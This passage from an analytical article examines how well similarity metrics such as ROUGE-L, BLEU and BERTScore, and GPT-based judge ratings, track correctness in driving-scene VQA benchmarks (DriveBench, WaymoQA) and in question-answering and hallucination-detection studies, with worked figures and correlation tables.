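| Behaviour, multiple choice | How will the car steer, and how fast will it go? | 200 | yes | no | yes |

The prompt requires the models to explain even their multiple-choice answers, so that the judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, can rate the explanations. Each model answers under 17 conditions: clean images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and completely black images.

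DriveBench never scores the same answer with both accuracy and ROUGE-L, as the metric list in the conference version of the paper confirms, so it can't show directly whether the two agree. It can show how ROUGE-L compares with the ratings on open questions, and how the ratings compare with accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

A model can also get high accuracy without looking at the images if one answer is correct for most questions. In the original DriveLM data, going straight ahead is the right answer to about 79% of the behaviour questions. Xie and colleagues chose a more balanced set of scenes, but "going ahead" is still correct for half of the perception questions. Two of the twelve models, both versions of LLaVA-1.5, always give that answer, so they score exactly 50% on these questions under every condition.

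### Similar ROUGE-L, different ratings

On open questions, Xie and colleagues found that ratings varied widely among answers with a ROUGE-L of about 0.2. Their averages for whole models show the same thing. The table gives results with clean images:

| Model | Prediction, ROUGE-L | Prediction, rating | Planning, ROUGE-L | Planning, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 51.3 | 0.07 | 75.8 |
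| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.23 | 49.4 | 0.12 | 61.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.19 | 45.1 | 0.06 | 31.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.21 | 22.0 | 0.09 | 29.2 |
| DriveLM-Agent | about 0.55 | 44.3 | 0.53 | 68.7 |

On the 61 prediction questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B has a slightly higher ROUGE-L than GPT-4o but less than half of GPT-4o's rating. Across the eleven models other than DriveLM-Agent, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the rating is −0.26. With so few questions, this is weak evidence of a negative relation, but the two scores clearly do not agree. GPT-4o writes long answers and the references are short, which lowers its ROUGE-L whether or not the answers are right.

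(DriveLM-Agent's prediction figure is the approximate ROUGE-L that the published supplement gives for its open answers. The detailed table in the January 2025 version can't be right, because its row for this model repeats the model's multiple-choice accuracies under all 17 conditions.)

DriveLM-Agent is the only model in the table fine-tuned on DriveLM answers. It has by far the highest ROUGE-L, but its rating on prediction is lower than GPT-4o's and Qwen2-VL 72B's. Xie and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught it the answer template. On planning, however, its rating is second only to GPT-4o's, so the contrast between the two scores is less general than they suggest.

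The results on black images are better evidence for the template explanation. With no visual information, DriveLM-Agent's ROUGE-L on planning falls only from 0.53 to 0.47, still more than three times the score of any other model with a usable figure. One planning reference reads "The action is to keep going at the same speed", followed by a stock reason and the remark that "the probability is high". An answer that replaces "keep going at the same speed" with "stop" and copies the rest would get a ROUGE-L of 0.84.

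Memorization could also contribute, because the 200 scenes come from DriveLM's training data and the model may have been trained on these answers. If so, it learned little of their content, since its accuracy on the perception multiple-choice questions is 40%, lower than it would be if the model always chose "going ahead".

The ratings are also automatic scores, so none of this proves that they are right and ROUGE-L is wrong. The multiple-choice questions provide a check on the ratings.

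### Do the ratings follow accuracy?

Xie and colleagues report that the ratings align closely with accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their evidence is a scatter plot of the two scores. Each point must be an average, probably for one model and image condition, because a single answer has an accuracy of either 0 or 1 and the accuracy axis ends at 0.6. The plot is therefore evidence that the averages agree, but it doesn't show whether the judge recognizes individual right answers.

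Some agreement is also built in, as the authors themselves say, because the prompt tells the judge to give points for a correct choice. The rubric for perception questions awards 50 points if the choice matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The other 50 are for recognizing the object (10), describing its location and surroundings (15), awareness of environmental conditions (15) and clear reasoning (10). If the judge follows the rubric, a model with accuracy a has an average rating of

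50 × a + e

where e is its average number of points for explanations. An accuracy lead of 10 percentage points is then worth 5 rating points, and e can vary by much more than that between models.

Human volunteers answered questions about 15 scenes without explaining their choices. They got 93.3% of the perception questions right, which should earn about 46.7 points under the rubric, and they averaged 47.7. InternVL2 8B got only 56.5% right, but its score was almost as high, at 46.6 points, because the judge also credited its explanations.

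Among the twelve models, the ratings still follow accuracy fairly well on perception. The rank correlation between the two is 0.82 for the multiple-choice questions, although much of that comes from two models with very low scores on both. (Readers who try to check this against the paper's main results will get different figures, because the perception ratings there are averages over multiple-choice and open questions.)

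The behaviour questions give a very different result. These are the people's results and those of the seven models whose accuracies appear in the main text:

| Who answered | Accuracy | GPT rating | Rating minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.7% | 65.0 | −1.7 |
| Phi-3.5 | 36.5% | 37.9 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.5% | 48.2 | 14.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 32.5% | 33.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 30.0% | 49.1 | 19.1 |
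| Phi-3 | 26.5% | 45.2 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 25.5% | 45.4 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 23.0% | 51.3 | 28.3 |

Qwen2-VL 72B has the lowest accuracy of the seven models but the highest rating, while Phi-3.5 has the highest accuracy but the second-lowest rating. The paper doesn't report a correlation between accuracy and rating, but its figures for the seven models give a Spearman correlation of −0.54.

That number is very uncertain. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Each accuracy rests on 200 questions and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of Phi-3, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 72B could easily be chance. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so several of these models hardly differ from guessing. The 13.5-point gap between Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL 72B is about three standard errors and is less likely to be chance.

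The detailed results also list LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy as 23.0% instead of 33.5%, which changes the correlation to −0.72. Adding the four other models with usable figures raises it to 0.36, but only because two of them, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Dolphins, are very poor on both measures. Without those two it is −0.17. So the behaviour ratings can be used to identify a model that fails almost completely, but there's no sign that they can be used to rank the rest by accuracy.

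### Where the extra points come from

The last column of the table suggests a reason. The people gave a bare choice, and their rating is nearly the same as their accuracy. With damaged images, the two figures still differ by at most about 6 points. The rating is also close to the accuracy for Phi-3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 13B, but the other five models have ratings 15 to 28 points above their accuracies.

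Some of those extra points must have gone to wrong answers. Even if the judge gave every right answer from Qwen2-VL 72B the full 100 points, those answers would account for only 23 points of its 51.3 average. The other 28.3 must come from the 77% of its answers that were wrong, which therefore averaged at least 28.3/0.77, or about 37 points each. The same calculation gives a minimum average of 27 points for GPT-4o's wrong answers, but only 2 for Phi-3.5's.

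Partial credit is one plausible explanation. A behaviour answer combines a steering class with a speed class. It scores 0 on accuracy if either part is wrong, but a judge may well give half the points for "going straight and driving slowly" when the correct answer is "going straight and driving fast". An answer that is just the letter of an option leaves less room for partial credit. Phi-3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 13B may have answered more like the people did, with a choice and little else.

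*DriveLM* reports the accuracy of steering and speed separately as well as together, which is a simple way to check for this. Each has five classes, so there are 25 possible combinations, and a model could be fairly good at both parts while rarely getting the combination right. Separate accuracies for DriveBench would show whether most of Qwen2-VL 72B's wrong answers got either steering or speed right. If so, its high rating would be partly deserved.

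### When the images are black

Comparing models mixes differences in accuracy with differences in style. Replacing a model's images with black ones at least keeps the model and the questions the same. These are the results on the perception multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Rating, clean | Accuracy, black | Rating, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.9 | 59.5% | 43.6 |
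| InternVL2 8B | 56.5% | 46.6 | 23.5% | 52.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 35.5 | 17.5% | 32.7 |
| Oryx | 51.0% | 18.0 | 19.0% | 20.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 38.2 | 23.5% | 21.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 33.0 | 34.5% | 4.2 |

InternVL2's accuracy falls by 33 points, but its rating rises by about 6. Its new rating is higher than that of the people, who chose correctly 93.3% of the time. Phi-3's accuracy falls by 37 points and its rating by only 3. The two scores agree more closely for Qwen2-VL 72B, whose accuracy falls by 36.5 points and whose rating falls by 17. That is close to the 18-point drop the rubric would produce if the explanations had stayed equally good.

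Some disagreements in this table may not be errors by the judge. The questions have three options, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%, and 17.5% is far below that. Models that can't see anything may decline to choose, or they may phrase their choice in a way the label extraction misses. In the second case, the judge could be right to give points for an answer that was counted as wrong in the accuracy figure.

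But some of the ratings are too low to fit the rubric. With clean images, Oryx is right 51% of the time and should get at least 25.5 points for correct choices alone, but its rating is 18.0. With black images, LLaVA-NeXT should get at least 17.3 but gets 4.2. Either the judge withheld the 50 points from many correct choices, or the judge and the accuracy script recorded different options as the model's choice. The judge must give each answer a separate sub-score for correctness, which would settle this, but the published tables contain only totals.

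That sub-score also affects item-level agreement. A judge who followed the rubric perfectly would give right answers 50 to 100 points and wrong answers 0 to 50, so the rating would separate them almost without error. But the less accurate of two models could get the higher average rating if it gave better explanations. The contrived metric described at the beginning had the opposite problem, since it ranked the models correctly but misjudged most of their answers.

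### One answer, three ratings

On open questions the rubric can't require an exact match, so the judge has to decide how close an answer is. The planning rubric gives up to 40 of its 100 points for the predicted action. The other 60 points are for reasoning (20), a statement of probability (15), awareness of context and safety (15) and concise writing (10).

In an example from Xie and colleagues, the reference for one planning question is that the car should keep going at the same speed. GPT-4o's answer is that a large truck is blocking part of the road and the car should slow down or stop. If the action counts as a class, this answer is wrong. The judge rated it three times, with more information each time:

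| What the judge received besides the rubric | Points for the action, out of 40 | Total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and answer | 35 | 86 |
| Reference, answer and question | 25 | 65 |
| Reference, answer, question and description of the object | 20 | 60 |

Xie and colleagues present the last rating as the most accurate of the three, but it still gives half the points to an action that contradicts the reference. A human reader might find that fair, because slowing down for a truck sounds sensible and the reference may be poor. A rating that gives credit for this reason measures whether the answer sounds reasonable rather than whether it agrees with the reference.

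Another example shows that partial credit can be inconsistent. The reference again says to keep going at the same speed. With the image, Qwen2-VL 72B recommends stopping for a stop sign and gets 10 of the 40 points for the action. With a black image, it guesses that there is a pedestrian or stationary object and recommends slowing down or stopping. Although this is the same kind of mistake, it gets 30 of the 40 points, and the total score is 77 instead of 43.

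The judge's scores can also vary too little. Xie and colleagues show its ratings of four models' lists of important objects in two different scenes with damaged images. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL got 60 both times, LLaVA-NeXT got 58 both times, and DriveLM-Agent got 40 both times. Each model also got the same six sub-scores in both scenes. All four got 0 out of 20 for the precision of the motion they predicted, though the question asked only which objects were important. The rubric also gives up to 30 points for concise writing and grammar, which a completely wrong answer could earn.

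The authors picked these examples to illustrate problems, so they don't show how often such ratings occur. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and a current one might follow the rubrics much better. But even a judge that follows the rubrics exactly will still reward explanations and good writing.

### How much accuracy counts in a combined score

The original *DriveLM* evaluation also uses different metrics for different questions. It scores behaviour questions by classification accuracy. For perception, prediction and planning, it uses a ChatGPT-3.5 rating and SPICE, an image-captioning metric that compares the structure of two texts. No answer gets both an accuracy and a similarity score, so the results provide little evidence about whether the two kinds of score agree.

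Some later work combines such results into one number. *Prune2Drive*'s combined score weights the GPT rating twice as heavily as accuracy (0.4 against 0.2), so a 5-point gain in rating offsets a 10-point loss in accuracy.

DriveBench's behaviour results show how these weights could affect a ranking. Phi-3.5 leads Qwen2-VL 72B by 13.5 points of accuracy, which would count for 2.7 points in the combined score. Qwen2-VL 72B leads by 13.4 points of rating, which would count for 5.3. If the models were equal on everything else, Qwen2-VL 72B would win by 2.6 points despite choosing the right answer less often. The combined score takes accuracy and rating from different questions, so this example only illustrates the weights.

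### WaymoQA: choosing the right answer and writing one

*WaymoQA* is a newer dataset with more metrics and more recent models. Its questions are about dangerous driving situations, such as what a car should do after swerving around a parked motorcycle into the path of oncoming traffic. The main test is multiple choice, with four human-written options per question, and is scored by accuracy. In a smaller comparison, seven models write open answers, which are scored with a GPT rating, BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

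| Model | Accuracy, images | Accuracy, video | GPT rating | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuned | 72.9% | 72.8% | 40.4 | 7.25 | 29.0 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 65.4% | 64.1% | 25.1 | 0.85 | 10.2 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 62.4% | 63.8% | 25.5 | 1.60 | 11.3 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.3% | 60.7% | 25.5 | 1.45 | 11.7 | 85.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 58.6% | 59.2% | 25.2 | 1.43 | 10.6 | 85.1 |
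| InternVL2, tuned on DriveLM | 43.6% | 50.3% | 23.1 | 2.96 | 15.7 | 85.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 37.0% | 41.4% | 25.3 | 1.59 | 11.5 | 84.6 |

Among the six models that weren't fine-tuned on WaymoQA, the most accurate, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, has the lowest BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The model tuned on DriveLM has the highest values on all three but the second-lowest accuracy, so choosing a model by any of these scores would have led to a poor choice. Across the six models, the rank correlation with accuracy is −0.60 for ROUGE-L, −0.49 for BLEU and −0.43 for BERTScore, though six models are too few to establish a negative relation.

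The GPT rating does slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.17, but it hardly separates the models. Five of the six are rated between 25.1 and 25.5, while their accuracies on image questions range from 37.0% to 65.4%. On the safety-critical questions, Qwen2.5-VL 32B is right more than twice as often as InternVL3.5 (62.6% against 28.9% with images), but their ratings are 19.9 and 20.0.

Fine-tuning on WaymoQA raised every score. Accuracy on image questions rose by 10.5 points, and ROUGE-L rose from 11.3 to 29.0. The model was trained only on open answers, so the accuracy gain can't come from learning the multiple-choice format. When the model was tested without images or video, its accuracy barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.5%, which also suggests that fine-tuning improved its use of visual input. The similarity scores rose along with accuracy, but they can't show how much of their increase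 came from better answers and how much from familiar wording.

Including this one model also changes the correlations substantially. The correlation for ROUGE-L rises from −0.60 to 0 because the model ranks first on both measures. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can therefore make a similarity score look like a good guide to accuracy, even when the score fails to correctly rank the models that were not fine-tuned.

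The accuracies and similarity scores come from different outputs, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the metrics are wrong. A model can be better at choosing the best of four options than at writing an answer, or the reverse. The paper treats the open answers as a supplement and notes that the differences between the untuned models are less clear in those answers. It uses multiple choice as the main test partly to avoid depending on an LLM judge.

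A small change to either benchmark would allow a cleaner comparison. The DriveBench models already explain each multiple-choice answer, so a tester could write a reference explanation for each of those 400 questions and report the AUROC of ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

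## How well do the scores separate right from wrong answers to questions?

Question-answering studies often score the same free-text answers for similarity and mark them right or wrong, which the driving benchmarks do not. The answers are names, dates and short phrases rather than classes from a fixed list. But most reference answers are a few words long and most answers are clearly right or wrong, so the task is close to classification with a very large number of classes.

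### Two models and three sets of questions

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on 3,610 questions from Google searches (NQ-Open), 3,842 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 4,150 reading-comprehension questions without their passages (SQuAD). GPT-4o mini judged each answer against the reference as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as wrong.

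The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the three sets, with which each similarity score separates answers the judge accepted from those it rejected. One prompt only asked for a brief answer, and the other also included five examples of short answers.

| Metric | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.921 | 0.878 |
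| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.627 |

When Llama was given no examples, a right answer had a higher ROUGE score than a wrong one in about 88% of pairs. As in *CUS-QA*, this is probably because right answers usually repeat the name in the reference. BERTScore does worse, perhaps because it gives a wrong name or year partial credit for being a name or a year. BLEU does worst, probably because most of these references have fewer than four words.

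Janiak and colleagues conclude that all these metrics are poor guides to correctness. That seems fair for BLEU, but an AUROC of 0.878 is fairly good. ROUGE does much worse when researchers use a fixed cut-off to label answers right or wrong.

### A cut-off that rejects right answers

Many researchers count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is above 0.3. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) traces this rule to a 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues. Suppose a reference of r words appears in full within an answer of n words. Recall is then 1 and precision is r/n, so

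ROUGE-L F1 = 2r/(n + r)

An answer that contains every word of the reference scores above 0.3 only if it is less than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. If the reference is a single word, the 0.3 threshold rejects every answer of six or more words, even if it contains that word. In one example from Janiak and colleagues, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". The model gives the right year in a 12-word sentence, which scores 2/13, or 0.15. In another, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the wrong answer scores 0.50 and passes.

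Errors like the first are the most frequent, and they have a large effect on measured accuracy:

| Questions | Model | No examples, ROUGE-L > 0.3 | No examples, judge | Five examples, ROUGE-L > 0.3 | Five examples, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Llama | 24.2% | 43.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| NQ-Open | Mistral | 7.8% | 39.0% | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| SQuAD | Llama | 20.2% | 25.0% | 22.0% | 18.3% |
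| SQuAD | Mistral | 5.8% | 25.3% | 16.0% | 22.6% |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 58.8% | 71.1% | 63.7% | 69.4% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 29.0% | 64.8% | 53.8% | 69.7% |

On SQuAD without examples, the judge rates the two models about equally accurate, but under the ROUGE rule Llama looks more than three times as accurate as Mistral. Mistral often gave longer answers than requested, and the rule counted these as wrong. Showing the models five short example answers narrows most of the gaps.

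Mistral's ROUGE scores can have an AUROC of 0.825 even if most right answers score below 0.3, because those answers can still score above most wrong ones.

Janiak and colleagues also had three people mark 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The published precision and recall are consistent with the counts below, with 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones. The agreement figures are consistent with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

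| Verdicts from | Wrong answers caught, of 70 | Right answers rejected, of 130 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L > 0.3 | 67 | 100 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 67 | 24 | 0.723 |

(The paper's text says at one point that ROUGE misses many errors, but its own figures show the opposite.)

ROUGE's value of 0.142 is probably lower than it would be on a random sample, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The counts imply 76 to 130 such disagreements among the 200 answers. The judge's 0.723 may be too low for the same reason. But the accuracies for all answers also show that the ROUGE rule tends to reject right answers, so that tendency isn't an artefact of the sample.

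A lower ROUGE-L cut-off can help. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared many automatic verdicts with human ones. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1 was among the three best methods, alongside two LLM judges. With a cut-off of 0.3 it was mediocre, and string exact match and BLEU with a cut-off of 0.6 were bad. A ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.1 allows up to 18 words around a one-word reference, compared with five at 0.3.

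But the best cut-off varies, and on some data no cut-off works well. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tuned the ROUGE-L cut-off for each of three models on the same answers that were then labelled, which is the most favourable test possible. Even with the best cut-offs, which were 0.03 to 0.07, ROUGE-L mislabelled 71 to 89 of about 300 answers per model, and most of the errors were now wrong answers that it accepted. For one model, it accepted 70 wrong answers and rejected 15 right ones. At such a low cut-off, a wrong answer can pass by sharing a single common word with the reference.

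### Eight classes of answer

A right-or-wrong verdict doesn't distinguish between incomplete answers, answers with false additions and answers that are simply wrong. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, define eight classes of answer and test whether metrics rank them in order. Their 8,827 examples use questions from school and university tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each candidate answer from a prompt containing the question, the reference answer and instructions for one class. Two annotators relabelled 1,638 of the answers between them, and their labels agreed with the intended classes with a kappa of 0.779.

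The table lists the classes from best to worst, with the first three tied. The examples are invented answers to the question "What is table salt made of?", for which the reference is "sodium and chlorine". The last column gives the average CAP score for real examples that the annotators put in each class. CAP (Context-Aware Precision) is the metric that Yotkova and colleagues propose.

| Class | Invented example | ROUGE-L of the example | Average CAP of the class |
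|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | sodium and chlorine | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Equivalent | Na and Cl | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Alternative but correct | small cubic crystals | 0 | 0.32 |
| Correct, with a true addition | sodium and chlorine in equal numbers | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Partial | sodium | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Correct, with a false addition | sodium and chlorine with iron | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Wrong | potassium and iodine | 0.33 | 0.15 |
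| Contradictory | neither sodium nor chlorine | 0.57 | 0.04 |

In this invented example, ROUGE-L correctly orders only 11 of the 25 pairs of classes in which one should score higher than the other. The flat contradiction outscores two of the three fully correct classes (paraphrases, alternatives and exact answers) because it repeats both element names.

The results on the 7,827 test examples are only slightly better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs from differently ranked classes in which the better answer has the higher score:

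| Metric | Pairwise accuracy | Class averages in the wrong order, of 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 51.6% | 14 |
| ROUGE-L | 55.4% | 12 |
| BERTScore | 56.2% | 11 |
| COMET | 61.1% | 9 |
| CAP | 77.7% | 4 |

COMET is a translation metric trained to predict human ratings. Pairwise accuracy resembles AUROC, except that the paper's formula counts a tie as a miss instead of half a success. BLEU gives many short answers a score of 0, so ties may partly explain its 51.6%.

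### How CAP works and where it fails

CAP compares statements instead of bare answers. A small language model first combines the question with the reference into one sentence, such as "Table salt is made of sodium and chlorine", and does the same with the candidate answer. A second model, trained for natural language inference (NLI), then estimates three probabilities for a pair of statements: that the first entails the second, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither, which is called neutral. With g for the reference statement and p for the candidate statement, the score in one direction is

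D(g → p) = P(entailment) + λ × P(neutral)

and CAP combines both directions:

CAP = α × D(g → p) + (1 − α) × D(p → g)

Yotkova and colleagues set λ to 0.30 and α to 0.85 after trying several values on 1,000 examples they kept out of the test. If the NLI model gives its predicted labels a probability of 1, two equivalent statements score 1 and two contradictory ones score 0.

Entailment can differ by direction when one statement contains more than the other. "Table salt is made of sodium and chlorine" entails that it contains sodium, but the reverse inference is neutral. The partial answer "sodium" therefore scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30, or about 0.90. A correct answer with a true addition reverses the two results, so it scores 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.41, even though the fuller answer is supposed to score higher than the partial one. On real pairs from these two classes, CAP ranked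 the fuller answer higher 16.3% of the time, compared with 27.4% for ROUGE-L.

The large α causes this error. With α = 0.5 both answers would score 0.65, and with α below 0.5 the fuller answer would score higher. On the 1,000 examples, raising α from 0.5 to 0.85 improved pairwise accuracy only from 76.2% to 77.0%.

CAP also underrates correct answers that differ from the reference. "Table salt is made of small cubic crystals" neither entails the reference nor follows from it, so it receives two neutral verdicts and scores 0.30. Yotkova and colleagues collected answers from three models to 1,000 of the questions and had people classify them. Of GPT-4o's 999 classified answers, 235 were correct but differed from the reference. These averaged 0.32 on CAP, barely above the 0.26 for its wrong answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct alternatives averaged 0.27, lower than the 0.39 for its wrong answers.

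Some errors arise before the NLI step. When a question came with several sentences of context, annotators found that 33% of the generated statements were unusable and another 10% had a changed meaning. The comparison also leaves out LLM judges, so it doesn't show whether CAP is better than asking a current LLM to judge the answers.

### Why ROUGE's results differ so much

ROUGE has an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92 on the answers from Llama and Mistral, but it orders only 55% of pairs correctly on the eight-class benchmark. Most of the difference probably comes from how the answers were produced.

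Llama and Mistral wrote their answers without access to the reference. Their correct answers usually contained the same name as the reference and their wrong answers usually a different one, so shared words were good evidence of correctness. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the reference, and its instructions often made shared words a poor guide to correctness. It had to use different words for an equivalent answer and reproduce part of the reference for a partial one. ROUGE-L ranked the equivalent answer above the partial one in only 23.2% of pairs. For a false addition, Haiku had to include the whole reference and then add an error, which ensured a high overlap.

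The benchmark also has about equal numbers of all eight classes, so false additions and contradictions make up about a quarter of it. They account for only 12 of GPT-4o's 999 answers. The benchmark's mix of classes helps find a metric's weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often those weaknesses matter for ordinary answers to such questions.

The two tests also differ in difficulty, because separating right from wrong answers is easier than deciding whether a partial answer is better than one with a false addition. ROUGE-L can't measure whether an addition is true. If the added words don't occur in the reference, they affect the score only through their number.

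When a model gives a class in a sentence, it may name the class in its own words, which is closer to the test of Llama and Mistral's answers, or copy the reference template with the wrong class, which is closer to the test of Haiku's contradictory answers.

### An expert's ratings of botanical answers

In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) compared similarity scores with a biodiversity expert's ratings. Their system answers questions in French about plant descriptions, such as the shape of a leaf or the colour of its hairs. The expert rated 100 answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including accuracy. The accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with BLEU, 0.29 with ROUGE-L and 0.32 with BERTScore.

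Even a good metric could have correlations this low on this sample, because few of the answers were bad. The average accuracy rating was 4.74 out of 5, so the 100 answers lost only 26 points in total. If the ratings were whole numbers, at least 74 answers got full marks and at most six got the lowest rating. Suppose 95 answers were right and five were wrong. By the formula given earlier for a right-or-wrong variable, a correlation of 0.32 would then mean that right answers scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on average than wrong ones. That is a larger gap than chrF had in *CUS-QA*, where the correlation was 0.59.

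Nainia and colleagues warn that answers with high scores may contain serious factual errors, but most of their printed examples show correct answers with low scores. One question asks the colour of the hairs on the underside of the leaflets, and the reference is "The hairs are white". The system's answer describes white hairs in a longer sentence and gets the top accuracy rating, but it scores 0.22 on ROUGE-L and 1.7 out of 100 on BLEU. Under the usual cut-off of 0.3, this answer would count as wrong.

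### What faulty labels do to later research

When researchers use these labels to test something else, such as a hallucination detector, errors of this kind affect the test results too. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement, and a detector is meant to identify one without a reference answer, for example from the model's uncertainty as it generated the text. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have used ROUGE-L to decide.

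Janiak and colleagues tested several detectors against both kinds of label. These are the AUROCs for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, without examples in the prompt:

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | −0.300 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | −0.247 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | −0.204 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −0.268 |
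| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | −0.107 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Its AUROC drops by 0.268 when the labels come from the judge instead of ROUGE, from apparently good to little better than guessing. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary, rises from last place to first. The other two detectors use the model's internal vectors. Janiak and colleagues adapted one of these, eRank, as a detector themselves, and they report it as a negative result because it looked promising only under ROUGE labels.

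With ROUGE labels, answer length is the best detector in the table. The ROUGE rule marks long answers as wrong, so any detector that responds to length will seem to detect errors. For Mistral, Eigenscore has a correlation of 0.89 with length, and eRank has 0.80. Wrong answers do tend to be longer, but the AUROC of length is only 0.634 with the judge's labels.

Random labelling errors couldn't produce this pattern. Let u be the share of wrong answers among those labelled right, and v the share of right answers among those labelled wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's score once the true verdict is fixed, then

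measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − u − v) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the human check, u was 3/33 and v was 100/167 for ROUGE, so the factor is 0.31. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.59. Random errors therefore make a good detector look worse, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) likewise reports that label noise lowers detection performance. Perplexity, however, looked much better with the worse labels. The judge's errors can't explain the gap either, because at its error rates in the human check, the AUROC of 0.584 it gave perplexity would correspond to a true value of about 0.62.

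*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains that if a detector and the labels share a bias, such as a dependence on length, the AUROC shifts systematically in that detector's favour. A larger test doesn't remove the error, and it makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Perplexity's AUROC for Llama on the same questions changed only from 0.709 to 0.700, and on TriviaQA it was higher with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's. Longer answers from Mistral tended to have lower perplexity, so perplexity's AUROC for Mistral under ROUGE labels should be below 0.5. Yet no published value is below 0.5, so the authors may have reversed scores that pointed the wrong way.

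### Repeating the same answer

To isolate the effect of length, Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's outputs without adding any information. They then measured a detector's AUROC again:

| Questions | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

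Repeating an answer can change its label because ROUGE-L gives lower scores to answers with extra words. With the reference "1813", the answer "In 1813" scores 2/3. Repeated once, it has four words and scores 2/5. Repeated twice, it has six words and scores 2/7, or 0.29, which is below the cut-off, so it is labelled wrong even though it is still right. As more labels depend on length, a detector that tracks length looks better.

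The paper doesn't name the detector. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those for perplexity, but the SQuAD value differs from perplexity's 0.516. The experiment shows that measured performance can rise without any change in the facts, though it's hard to say which detectors this applies to.

### Which right answers the labels reject

Two equally accurate sets of labels can have opposite effects on a detector's AUROC. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 and 0.4 for two right answers, and 0.5 and 0.2 for two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. If a faulty label marks the right answer with confidence 0.4 as wrong, the AUROC rises to 1. If it marks the one with confidence 0.9 as wrong instead, the AUROC falls to 1/3.

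Ilia and Aziz studied this problem with seven measures of a model's uncertainty. They collected answers from four models to 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of which were ambiguous. People marked every answer, which gave a trustworthy ranking of the seven measures for each of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Ilia and Aziz then replaced the human verdicts with automatic ones. They called an automatic method good if its F1 against the human verdicts was above 0.7 and bad if it was below 0.3.

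These are averages over the combinations, calculated from their published figures:

| Source of the labels | AUROC of the truly best measure | AUROC of the truly worst measure |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Good automatic methods | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Medium automatic methods | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Bad automatic methods | 0.65 | 0.70 |

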